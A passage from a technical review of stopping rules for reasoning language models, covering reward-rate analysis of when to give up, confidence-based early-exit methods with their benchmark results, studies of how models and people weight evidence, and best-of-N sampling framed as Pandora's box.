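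| Tokens without a jump | Chance that the question is solvable | Gain per thousand tokens | Chance of ending with the right answer | Value of continuing, after token costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 60% | 0.27 | 49% | 0.34 |
| 4,000 | 35% | 0.16 | 24% | 0.12 |
| 6,000 | 17% | 0.07 | 6% | 0.01 |
| 6,930 | 11% | 0.05 | 0% | 0 |

The fourth column is a calibrated forecast for a model that follows this rule. The forecast falls until a jump raises it to 90%, but its expected change is zero. For example, the chance of a jump in the first 2,000 tokens is 51%, and without one the forecast falls to 49%. Its expected value is therefore 0.51 × 90% + 0.49 × 49%, or about 70%, which is where it started.

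The rule compares only the immediate gain from more thinking with the reward the same tokens could earn on other problems. This works here because the gain keeps falling until a jump comes, so if continuing isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later. The rule would fail if the key step needed 2,000 tokens of groundwork, as it did on the flat start of Ding and colleagues' accuracy curve.

More generally, let s be the initial chance that the question is solvable, λ the rate at which the key step arrives, G the gain from solving and c the price per thousand tokens. The giving-up time in thousands of tokens is

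(1/λ) · ln[ s/(1 − s) · (λG/c − 1) ],

provided that sλG is greater than c. Otherwise the model should not start. Doubling the price in the example brings the giving-up time down to 5,300 tokens. If the key step arrives twice as fast, it falls to 4,200, and if it arrives half as fast, it rises to 10,600. But at rates below about 0.07 per thousand tokens, the search isn't worth starting, so the longest searches come at intermediate difficulty, as they did with the dots.

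For a model that maximizes reward rate, a token penalty of 0.05 corresponds to an overhead of about 11,000 tokens per question. If the overhead were 2,000 tokens, the best rate would be 0.15 right answers per thousand tokens, and the model should give up on a question after about 4,200 tokens.

Having a cutoff matters more than setting it exactly. The value of the search is 0.55 if the model gives up after 6,900 tokens, 0.51 if it gives up after 4,000, and 0.54 if it waits until 10,000. Waiting for 32,000 tokens lowers the value to 0.32, because the model uses so many tokens on unsolvable questions.

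If the confidence threshold for answering collapses smoothly, later answers are less and less likely to be right. In the jump model, an answer that follows the key step is right 90% of the time whether it comes after 500 tokens or 6,500. At the giving-up time, accuracy drops straight to zero. Any confidence threshold between 0 and 90%, including one that falls smoothly, would produce the same behaviour up to that time, so stopping times alone can't show that a model uses a collapsing threshold.

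If the question were known to be solvable, a model would gain 0.45 per thousand tokens for as long as it searched, and it should never give up.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applied survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to sudden changes in a model's likely answer. The same methods could estimate the arrival rate λ from recorded chains. The giving-up decision resembles one in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), where an exit policy either returns the current answer or abstains because the question appears unsolvable within the budget.

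### False answers and the value of checking

Stopping as soon as confidence jumps is premature if the jump can lead to a false answer. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, Scalena and colleagues' counts imply that 41% of chains contained, before the boundary, at least one confident answer that differed from the final one. The model gave these answers an average probability of 0.69. They tended to recur when the model attempted the same problem again, so starting over may not expose them.

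In the jump model, 10% of answers are wrong after the key step. Suppose a check takes 500 tokens, worth 0.025, and catches three-quarters of the wrong answers without rejecting any right ones. If resuming the search after catching a mistake is worth 0.5, the check gains 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375 on average. This is more than 0.025, so the reasoning model should run the check. An answer that passes has a 2.7% chance of being wrong. A second check of the same quality would gain only about 0.010, even if it were independent of the first, so the reasoning model should then stop.

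Checks are worth less late in a search. If a wrong answer doesn't indicate whether the question is solvable, resuming after 4,000 tokens is worth only 0.12, and the first check gains 0.009. The check would still be worthwhile if wrong answers did harm. If each one earned −1 instead of 0, detecting it would add as much as 0.075 to the check's value, even if the model then gave up.

Scalena and colleagues' early-exit results suggest that some waiting is worthwhile in practice. When gpt-oss-20b stopped at the probe's first positive reading on MATH-500, it kept 89% of its full accuracy of about 80% and saved 39% of its tokens. When it waited for five positive readings in a row, it kept 98% and saved 26%. For a chain of 500 tokens, roughly the typical length there, the extra wait takes 65 tokens and gains about 7 points of accuracy. That is worthwhile unless a thousand tokens are worth more than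 about 1.1 right answers. Finishing the chain takes another 130 tokens and gains 1.6 points, which is worthwhile if a thousand tokens are worth less than about 0.12 right answers. At the jump model's value of 0.05, letting these short chains finish would be the best of the three policies.

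## Counting letters as a test with a known stream of evidence

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) puts all the evidence in the prompt, which avoids having to work out what each sentence of a chain of thought contributes. The model sees one capital letter per turn of a conversation and has to say which of two target letters came up more often.

As in the +1/−1 task, an ideal observer only has to track the lead of one target letter over the other, so every letter counts equally, wherever it comes in the sequence. Counting all the letters removes all doubt, which watching the dots never does.

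### Measuring the weight of each letter

Xue and colleagues tested seven models: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-E2B, Gemma-4-E4B, Inkling-Small and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B. None uses more than 12 billion parameters per token, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

Sequences had 20, 40 or 60 letters. Coherence, the difference between the two counts as a share of the target letters, was 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. At 40 letters, the counts ranged from 21 versus 19 to 24 versus 16. In one condition, about a fifth of the letters were distractors that the model had to ignore. Each model received 200 sequences per condition, and the prompt stated the length and the approximate proportions in advance.

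In the main experiment, the software filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply after every letter except the last. The model then answered twice from that same history, once directly and once after up to 4,096 tokens of thinking.

To find out which letters influenced the answer, Xue and colleagues took the difference between the model's scores for the two target letters, which is its log odds for one over the other. They regressed this difference, y, on the sequence:

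y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T

Here xᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which target letter came at position i, and 0 for a distractor. The integration weight wᵢ is how much a target letter at that position shifts the log odds. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, keeps the estimates stable when fitting up to 60 weights to only 200 sequences. A perfect counter would have the same weight at every position. The overall size of the weights depends on how decisive the model is, so only how they vary across positions shows whether it counts evenly.

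### Direct answers and answers after thinking

Without thinking, the models scored about as badly as guessing. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better, and always saying 50–50 scores 0.69. The models' average was worse than this in every condition except the two with the highest coherence. A model can score worse than 0.69 and still be right more than half the time, because confident wrong answers raise the score a lot. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time but always 90% sure would score 0.98.

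In direct answers, the first letters had slightly more weight than those that followed. The weights stayed low through most of the sequence and rose steeply at the end. Relying on recent letters loses a lot of accuracy. An observer who remembered only the last 10 letters of a 22–18 sequence would be right 64% of the time.

Scores fell as the sequences got longer, even though the difference between the counts grew from 2 to 6. An accumulator that added independent noise with each letter would do better on longer sequences, because the difference grows in proportion to the number of letters, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Direct answers therefore don't behave like a drift-diffusion model that keeps all its evidence.

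Thinking improved the scores at every length and coherence, and made the weights nearly uniform. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the model usually went back through the letters and wrote out intermediate counts, and sometimes it counted again to check. When it answered, its attention to the original letters still went mostly to the first and last ones, as in direct answers, but it also attended to the counts it had written.

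Xue and colleagues conclude that thinking probably builds a count that the model didn't have before. The model may instead form a count as the letters arrive but fail to use it in a direct answer. They can't rule this out because they didn't search the model's internal activations for such a count. They cite work that found a commercial model keeping a running count of characters to predict line breaks, so the architecture doesn't prevent a model from counting this way.

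### Recounting and the length of thought

An accumulator updates its total as each letter arrives and does not need to store the letter afterward. A model that recounts starts after the last letter and has to go through the whole list. In all seven models, reasoning grew markedly longer as the number of letters increased. It became shorter as coherence rose, but this effect was weaker, and distractors hardly changed its length.

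An observer who samples until reaching a fixed confidence would instead need time roughly proportional to one over the square of the coherence, so lowering coherence from 0.20 to 0.05 would multiply that time by about 16. Sequence length would matter only if the letters ran out first.

The models could have stopped well even though coherence had a weak effect. When a model recounts 40 letters, the answer is certain once one letter has appeared 21 times. In a random order, this happens after 34.4 letters on average for the clearest sequences (24–16) and after 39.1 for the closest (21–19). Even a model that stopped as soon as it was certain would therefore count only 14% further on the closest sequences than on the clearest.

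Xue and colleagues argue that such a simple operation should need little computation, and that models repeat that computation on every trial. Recounting is wasteful compared with a model that could keep the count as it went, but probably worthwhile compared with the same model's direct answers. If thinking raised accuracy from 50% to 90%, and every thousand tokens reduced the reward by 0.05, as in the jump model, recounting would be worthwhile up to 8,000 tokens, about twice the experiment's limit.

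The main experiment provides no evidence about when to stop sampling, because the model had received every letter before it could think or answer. It could only choose how much to recompute.

### People also weight evidence unevenly

Xue and colleagues describe counting as something people and animals do automatically, but they didn't run a matching experiment on people. An earlier study from the same research group suggests that people aren't ideal counters either. In *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence*, Keung, Hagen and Wilson (2020) played people 20 clicks in one second, each in the left or right ear, and asked which side had more. Of 133 people, 53% gave most weight to the middle clicks, 31% to the early ones and 4% to the late ones. Only 12% weighted all clicks about equally. Uneven weighting accounted for roughly 27% of errors. In *Humans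 Learn to Weight Evidence Unevenly Over Time*, Xiong, Li and colleagues also describe uneven weighting within trials as a way people systematically depart from the optimum.

Few of these people therefore emphasized recent evidence as the models did when answering directly. After thinking, the models weighted the evidence more evenly than most of the people did. The comparison is loose, because clicks at 20 per second are too fast to count in words and people cannot go back to them, whereas the letters stay in the model's context.

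Uneven weights can also reveal that an observer stopped using the evidence before it ended. According to *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, one explanation for extra weight on early evidence in moving-dots experiments is that observers integrate evidence only until they reach a threshold, after which the rest of the display no longer affects their choice. A model that silently settled on an answer halfway through the letters would likewise give little weight to the later ones. When models answer directly, they give more weight to later letters than to earlier ones, so their weights show no sign of an early threshold.

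### Early answers in repeated games

In a second experiment, the models decided when to answer. Each conversation contained ten games of up to 20 letters, which the model played without thinking. After each letter, it could wait or name one of the targets, which ended the game. It then learned only whether its answer was right. The seven models played 28,000 games in total, and about 12% ended before the last letter.

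Answering early had no benefit, because every conversation had ten games however quickly the model finished them. The best policy was therefore to wait until the answer was certain. The prompt gave the proportions as about 0.55 and 0.45, which means counts of 11 and 9 in 20 letters without distractors. An observer who treated these proportions as exact could be certain of the answer once a letter had appeared ten times, which takes 17.5 letters on average.

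Stopping much sooner would greatly reduce accuracy in this game, because the late letters are the most informative. The letter with the higher count is the right answer 55% of the time after one letter, 60% after five, 66% after nine, 78% after 15 and always after 19. If the counts are tied at nine each, the remaining two letters must both be the more frequent one, so the observer should wait for the next letter. In the mixture with coin flips, a tie late in the decision was a reason to guess.

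Some of the early answers may have been safe, while others reduced accuracy without any benefit. Xue and colleagues left these games out when they estimated the weights, and they didn't examine how when the models answered related to the lead at that point. The experiment therefore shows that models sometimes stop early, but not whether they stop at a threshold.

Over the ten games, the models became more confident, meaning their choices became less random, but their scores got worse. They gave more weight to the final letter in the last three games than in the first three. In the four models whose attention Xue and colleagues could record, the share of attention on the current game's letters when they answered fell from 4.5% to 3.8%.

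Rising confidence, rather than falling accuracy, may account for some of the worsening in the scores. If a model stayed right 60% of the time while its confidence rose from 70% to 90%, its score would worsen from 0.70 to 0.98. Practice, feedback and conversation length also increased together, so any of them could have caused the change. Whatever the cause, a stopping rule based on the model's raw confidence could end the tenth game sooner than the first even if the evidence were no better.

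### People and models gathering their own evidence

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 people with a wide range of models on a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable each round, and then names the biased button.

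A perfect player would succeed in 67.8% of games, and people succeeded in about 61%. Guiomar and colleagues split the shortfall into a sampling loss, from pressing uninformative buttons, and an inference loss, from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Eight models with extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. Extended reasoning reduced these models' inference loss by 10.9 points compared with low reasoning effort, but reduced their sampling loss by only 3.0.

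They also fitted a memory parameter to each player's choices. It is positive if recent results count more, negative if early ones do, and zero if all count equally. Extended reasoning usually moved the models' values towards zero, which agrees with the flatter weights in the letter task.

Here too, models can reason by recounting. In one game, gpt-oss-20b at low effort noted only that button C had come up red twice, and wrongly chose C. At high effort, it listed all 15 rounds, tallied the colors for each button, repeated the tally and correctly chose A, which had the highest share of red.

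Comparing shares can misweigh this evidence, though, because it ignores how many times each button was pressed. A button that came up red on its only press would rank above one that came up red five times out of six, although the second is about twice as likely to be the biased one. So a model can recover every observation by recounting and still weigh the evidence wrongly.

The game doesn't measure when players stop gathering evidence, because the instructions announce the number of rounds and nobody can answer early. Models control only how long they think in each round. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000–12,000 tokens per sampling round and 2,000–5,000 on the final decision, even though reasoning generally improved the final decision more than it improved sampling. This suggests that the model could have divided its tokens better, but testing that would require measuring the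 gain from the last thousand tokens in each phase, not the average gain.

### Telling evidence from the clock

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured stopping directly. Their agents answered questions with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text, and they could answer at any point within eight actions. Because failed searches accumulate with time, an agent that stops after a fixed number of steps can look as if it is responding to evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. They took the chance of answering when the agent had judged every result useless, and subtracted the chance when it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The difference is zero for an agent that stops after a fixed number of steps and positive for one that responds to the run of failures.

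For all four open models, the difference was slightly negative, between −0.02 and −0.11, although the models recognized 97–100% of a failing tool's results as useless. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the three smaller models mostly answered at the last one. Doubling the limit moved their answers to the sixteenth action. With a penalty of 0.05 per search and a reward of 1 for a right answer, they still answered at the deadline. Thinking made Qwen3-32B answer much sooner, whether or not the evidence justified it.

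The letter games allow the same comparison. After twelve letters, for example, a model that responds to evidence should answer more often when the counts are 8–4 than when they are 6–6. About 3,400 of the existing games ended early, which may be enough for a first test.

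## Stopping at a fixed level of confidence

Most early-exit methods for reasoning models are fixed-confidence rules, which end the chain of thought once some measure of confidence or stability reaches a preset level.

### How an early-exit rule works

DEER, which many later papers use as a baseline, follows the usual steps. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the software looks for likely turning points in the chain, such as the word "Wait". At each one it makes the model write a trial answer and averages the probabilities of that answer's tokens. If the average exceeds the threshold, the software ends the thinking and the model gives its final answer. If not, the software discards the trial answer and the chain continues.

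Frequent checks give more chances to stop, but each check uses tokens on a trial answer. If trial answers add a fraction h to the tokens, stopping after a fraction f of the chain saves tokens only when f(1 + h) is below 1. The method in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* forces an answer after every paragraph, which adds 45–85% to the length of the full chain. If these answers are evenly spread, the method has to stop within the first 54–69% of the chain to save tokens. DEER checks much less often, and its trial answers added only 2% when Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) ran it on Qwen3-4B in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*.

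### Entropy after the closing marker

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid trial answers altogether. After each paragraph they append the marker that closes the thinking, usually with the words "Final answer:", and compute the entropy of the model's next token, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the token and about 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely. The method then updates a running mean M and a running variance V:

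M ← (1 − α)M + αH

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

It stops when V falls below a threshold. With α = 0.2, V reflects roughly the last five paragraphs.

This rule requires the entropy to be steady, not low, so it can stop while the model still gives two answers similar probabilities, provided that more thinking no longer changes them. This makes it closer to the reward-rate rule than a confidence threshold is, because it responds to whether thinking is still having an effect. But more thinking may still help after a pause in progress, as the flat start of Ding and colleagues' accuracy curve showed.

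Each check takes about as much computation as generating one token. On MATH-500, the signal worked about as well as confidence in a five-token trial answer, with a fifth of the computation. A small model can also compute the signal from a larger model's chain. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 4-billion-parameter model to do the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose token probabilities they couldn't access.

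On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the method used 12–22% fewer tokens than fixed limits per question, with no loss of accuracy. For GPQA Diamond, Wang and colleagues reported results only for questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time. On questions it couldn't solve, the entropy often never settled, and the model used its whole budget of 10,000 tokens. Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on all questions in four benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, the method used 19% fewer tokens, but average accuracy fell from 78.4% to 73.6%.

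### Agreement between successive answers

In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) make the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and stop it when it gives the same answer a set number of times in a row. The table gives their results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full thinking | Accuracy with the agreement rule | Tokens saved |
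|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

The rule resembles voting, but the votes are not independent. Successive forced answers come from chains that differ by a single sentence, so a provisional mistake will usually recur until the model corrects it. Several matching answers may therefore be hardly better evidence than one. Forcing these answers also added 56% to the reasoning tokens in Hosseini and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B.

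Liu and Wang got better results with a trained probe that predicts when the answer will stop changing. On MATH-500, it reduced the same Qwen model's token use by 17% and its accuracy by one point. On GPQA Diamond, it reduced token use by 18% and accuracy by three points.

Combining agreement with confidence also helps. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, score each candidate answer in the most recent steps by a weighted average of how often it appears and how confident the model is when it does. They stop the chain when the best score exceeds a threshold. Across four models and five mathematics benchmarks, this saved 21–30% of tokens on average and lost 1.2 to 2.0 points.

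### Choosing the threshold from held-out data

The thresholds so far were set by trial and error, but *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets its own with a statistical guarantee. It trains a linear probe on the model's activations to estimate the probability that stopping now would give the same answer as the full chain. The probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds very little overhead.

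They then test thresholds on 450 chains that the probe was not trained on, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the error rate exceeds the tolerance. They keep lowering the threshold as long as they can reject this hypothesis, and use the last threshold that passed. Because they test in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, they need no correction for trying many thresholds.

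A simplified version counts the chains whose answers would change. Suppose the tolerance is 10% and we accept a 10% risk of choosing a threshold that violates it. With 450 chains, a threshold passes if it would change the answers of at most 36 of them, or 8%. If the true rate were above 10%, a count this low would occur less than 10% of the time.

On questions from the same collection as the calibration data, the method removed up to 60% of thinking tokens without loss of accuracy in three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters. This test had only 50 questions, so one answer changed accuracy by two percentage points and a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed. The method removed up to 20% of thinking tokens on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500.

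The guarantee concerns agreement with the full chain's answer, not correctness. A chain that stops early on the same wrong answer it would have reached anyway counts as a success. This fits the reward-rate rule well, since thinking that can't change the answer adds no reward. The probe also tended to shorten chains on unsolved problems first. Wu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict correctness, but it was overconfident and missed its error targets. They expected this, because no amount of thinking can meet a correctness target on questions the model can't solve.

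The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration set. Conformal Thinking also sets its threshold from held-out chains, and *Calibration-Free Early Stopping* reports that thresholds chosen for Qwen3-8B on AIME worked poorly for other models and benchmarks. At strict error targets, often no threshold qualified, and at looser ones the threshold was stricter than necessary and wasted tokens.

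### Tests that remain valid at every check

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate at one preset time will raise more false alarms if we run it after every paragraph and stop at the first positive result. An e-process avoids this by measuring the evidence against the null hypothesis as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against that hypothesis. Each observation φ, which lies between −1 and 1, multiplies the wealth by 1 + λφ, where λ is the stake chosen before the observation.

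If the null hypothesis is true, φ is zero or negative on average given everything seen so far, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.1, the rule stops once the wealth has grown tenfold, and the bound holds however often we check.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping* applies this to the number of successive paragraphs with the same forced answer, capped at eight and scaled between 0 and 1. One gambler bets that this signal is above its own slow-moving average. At the maximum stake of 0.5, a signal that stays 0.4 above the average multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2 with each paragraph, so 13 paragraphs are enough for the model to stop and answer. A second gambler bets that the signal is falling. If the second gambler wins first, the model abstains and passes the question to a fallback.

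Across three models and four mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy with full thinking was 72.6%. When the new method could not abstain, it reached 69.0% with at most 80% of the tokens and 56.7% with at most half, counting the tokens used by the probes. The best versions of Conformal Thinking reached 68.3% and 54.5% after calibration on 50 chains. This gain in accuracy is small, so the new method's main advantage is that it needs no calibration data. With abstention, the gap at half the tokens was much larger, with 57.4% for the new method and 44.1% for Conformal Thinking.

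The guarantee only limits how often the rule stops when the signal has no tendency to rise above its average, but answers tend to settle as a chain goes on, whether they are right or wrong. At α = 0.1, the rule stopped 26% of all chains on a wrong answer when full thinking would have got the question right, and at α = 0.01 it did so for 13%. The paper also derives a looser bound for signals that tend to rise, which multiplies α by the gambler's average final wealth. That average was between 158 and 1,118 in the experiments, so at α = 0.1 the bound on the probability is about 16 or more, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

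Other guarantees cover different events. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats early exit as detecting a change point in the entropy of the model's answers, with a limit on false alarms. Change-point detection suits evidence that arrives in jumps. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) limits wrong submissions by calibrating which completed answers to release, but it doesn't determine when thinking should stop.

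### What a fixed threshold costs when difficulty is mixed

If confidence is well calibrated, stopping at 95% limits errors to about 5% of the chains that reach the threshold, but it doesn't limit the time spent on chains that don't reach it. Hosseini and colleagues found that chains on AIME problems averaged 12,000 tokens when the final answer was right and more than 25,000 when it was wrong. Qwen3-4B got 69% of these problems right, so the wrong chains accounted for about half of all tokens. DEER can't cut a wrong chain short if the model's confidence stays below the threshold.

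Their own method, CoDE-Stop, therefore has two ways to stop. The first is a confidence threshold, as in DEER. The second uses changes in confidence, and flags step i if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55,

where cᵢ is the confidence at that step. The left side is what the next confidence would be if the latest change repeated itself. A fall from 0.7 to 0.6 predicts 0.5 and gets a flag, whereas a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 predicts 0.7 and doesn't. The method adds up the flags, with more weight on early steps, and ends the chain when the total reaches a limit.

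The table shows Qwen3-4B's averages over AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Token counts include the tokens used for probing. The last two columns give the corresponding reward rates, assuming that wrong answers only waste time.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Right answers per million tokens, overhead 2,000 | Right answers per million tokens, overhead 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
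| Full thinking | 78.4% | 8,344 | 76 | 43 |
| DEER | 77.4% | 6,294 | 93 | 47 |
| Entropy after the closing marker | 73.6% | 6,777 | 84 | 44 |
| Agreement between answers | 51.1% | 3,191 | 98 | 39 |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9% | 5,960 | 97 | 48 |

The agreement rule loses 27 points of accuracy, yet it has the highest reward rate when overhead is low. With an overhead of 10,000 tokens, it has the lowest. It would also earn almost nothing if a wrong answer lost as much as a right one earned, because its accuracy is only 51%. CoDE-Stop was slightly less accurate than DEER on all four models tested, but used fewer tokens. Its reward rate is higher on every model unless the overhead exceeds about 16,000 tokens. Hosseini and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, looked for a good balance of accuracy and tokens, but that doesn't show which method earns the most per unit of time.

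*OS-Pruner* proves that a fixed threshold can do arbitrarily worse than the best stopping rule, even if the threshold is chosen optimally and the chance of being right is known exactly. Its objective is accuracy minus a penalty per token. The proof uses two kinds of chain that look equally unpromising. Suppose every chain currently has a 5% chance of being right. Half of them will certainly reach the right answer after another 1,000 tokens, and the other half will write 20,000 more tokens and end up wrong. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, continuing is worth 0.95 for the first kind and −1 for the second.

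The best policy continues only the first kind and earns 0.50 on average. A confidence threshold has to treat both kinds alike, so it earns 0.05 if it stops them and −0.025 if it continues them. We can make the ratio of the best policy's reward to the threshold's as large as we like by lowering the initial 5% and lengthening the hopeless chains.

This is a worst case that assumes the best policy can tell the two kinds apart. In practice, the advantage varied. On MATH-500, *OS-Pruner*'s learned policy gave a 7-billion-parameter model 78.1% accuracy with 1,325 tokens, while a fixed-threshold classifier of the same design gave 76.9% with 2,247. For gpt-oss-20b, the policy used fewer tokens than the classifier (728 vs. 1,055) but was less accurate (89.4% vs. 92.0%).

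### Thresholds that change

A changing threshold could be better in theory, but a limited search found no study that compared a constant threshold with a gradually falling one on the same reasoning traces. The closest match is a variant of DEER that Hosseini and colleagues built to test whether length alone is a useful signal. It stops at DEER's usual confidence or after 40 reasoning steps, whichever comes first, which is equivalent to a constant threshold that then drops to zero. It used fewer tokens than plain DEER on chains that ended in wrong answers, and CoDE-Stop used even fewer at the same accuracy.

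CoDE-Stop's confidence threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The method's success doesn't show that a rising threshold is better, because it also adds the rule for unstable chains. The threshold also stops rising after two steps, so it is constant for most of a long chain.

Constant thresholds can be optimal for language models too. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the best threshold for models that repeatedly revise their output is the same at every stage. The proof describes the current output by a single score and makes the payoff proportional to it. As with moving dots of known difficulty, the stage then adds no information beyond the score about what further work would achieve. The stage may well add information in a chain of thought, where difficulty is mixed.

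Even then, the gain from gradually lowering the threshold could be small, as it was in perceptual tasks. Researchers could measure this gain with little compute by replaying stored chains that have a forced answer at each checkpoint. They would tune a fixed threshold and a falling one on half of the questions, then compare their reward rates on the other half.

Another approach changes the threshold between questions. *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFRAIN, which stops when a step mostly repeats an earlier one, as measured by a sentence encoder. The chain must already contain a provisional answer, and the step must include a phrase such as "let me check". Before each question, a bandit algorithm chooses the similarity threshold from a short list. It usually favours thresholds that have recently done well but sometimes tries others.

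The score for each attempt is the model's confidence in its answer minus λL/L̄, where L is the number of tokens used and L̄ is their running average. Each token therefore lowers the score by λ/L̄. This penalty would equal the reward rate if λ were the average score multiplied by the output's share of total time, but Sun and colleagues fix λ in advance. The algorithm also learns from confidence instead of correctness, so it can favour thresholds that produce confident mistakes.

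REFRAIN cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 36% on GSM8K, 39% on MATH-500 and 54% on CommonsenseQA, with accuracy within a point of full thinking. On GPQA Diamond it cut token use by 22% and appeared to raise accuracy from 53.5% to 60.1%, but the gain disappeared under two other prompts. On MATH-500, learning the threshold gave 91.2% accuracy, against 88.4% for picking one at random from the list. Sun and colleagues don't report a comparison with the best single threshold, which would show whether learning the threshold helps.

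### When confidence is miscalibrated

A threshold on raw confidence limits errors only if a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy throughout the chain. Ding and colleagues had to correct for overconfidence that grew along the chain. With their corrections, and if only two options are in contention, a raw confidence of 95% corresponds to an 86% chance of being right at the start and 67% at the end. A fixed threshold on raw confidence therefore amounts to a falling threshold on accuracy, and the rate at which it falls has nothing to do with the value of time. Keeping the chance of being right at 90% would require a raw confidence of 97% at the start and 99.99% at the end.

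Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence grew over time even in chains that ended in wrong answers, and that early confidence readings separated right chains from wrong ones better than late readings did. This may be one reason for a threshold on raw confidence to rise as the chain gets longer.

Noise causes errors even if confidence is right on average, because the rule stops at the first reading above the threshold. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and each reading independently has a 2% chance of exceeding 95% by accident. After 40 readings, there is a 55% chance that at least one has exceeded 95%. Averaging over several steps reduces this problem. When Li and colleagues used single readings to stop an 8-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 55% for full thinking.

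Adjusting the threshold may not be enough. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tried confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 with a 7-billion-parameter model. On OlympiadBench, even the strict thresholds stopped many reasoning chains too early. On GPQA Diamond, the thresholds that avoided stopping too early saved few tokens. Trained probes also have trouble with hard questions. The probe in *TERMINATOR* (2026) showed a sharp rise in confidence at the exit point on MATH-500, but not on AIME 2025 or GPQA.

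Results for the same method can also differ greatly between implementations. Using DEER with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Li and colleagues measured 92.9% accuracy with a third fewer tokens, while Sun and colleagues measured 51.2% with 84% fewer. Sun's version evidently stopped much earlier. A published threshold is therefore only a starting point for anyone who changes the prompt, the checkpoints or the way of measuring confidence.

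## Stopping when the forecast gain no longer covers the cost

A confidence threshold depends only on the current answer, but the value of continuing also depends on how much further work would improve it. Some stopping rules estimate that improvement and compare it with the work required. This improvement is easiest to estimate when attempts are independent and each receives a score.

### Best-of-N sampling as Pandora's box

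In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N separate answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as a box in Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. In this problem, each box has an opening cost and contains a reward drawn from a known distribution. You may open as many boxes as you like, but you keep only one reward. *The Gittins Index* (2025) uses the same problem as its introductory example.

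Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price τ, the value at which the box's expected excess over τ equals its cost c:

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c,

where v is the reward inside. If you already hold a reward above τ, opening the box costs more than it gains on average. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) gives the full rule: open the boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stop once your best reward exceeds the highest price among the closed boxes.

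When all the answers come from one model, every box has the same cost, so the threshold τ is constant. As with moving dots of known difficulty, earlier draws don't help predict later ones. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.005. Then (1 − τ)²/2 = 0.005, so τ is 0.9. The rule takes 10 draws on average and yields an average score of 0.90 after costs, compared with 0.86 for the best fixed number of draws, which is 13.

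To maximize reward rate, c should equal the highest achievable reward rate multiplied by the time per draw. In this example, c = 0.005 is right only if the overhead between questions takes as long as 180 draws. If the overhead is a tenth of a draw, the best threshold is about 0.05, and the model should almost always submit its first answer.

Drawing one answer at a time also makes the user wait. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw a first batch in parallel and then decide whether to draw a second. They convert each score to its rank among the answers the model would give to that prompt, which makes the expected gain easy to calculate. If the best answer so far beats 90% of the model's answers, four more would raise that figure by 1.8 percentage points on average.

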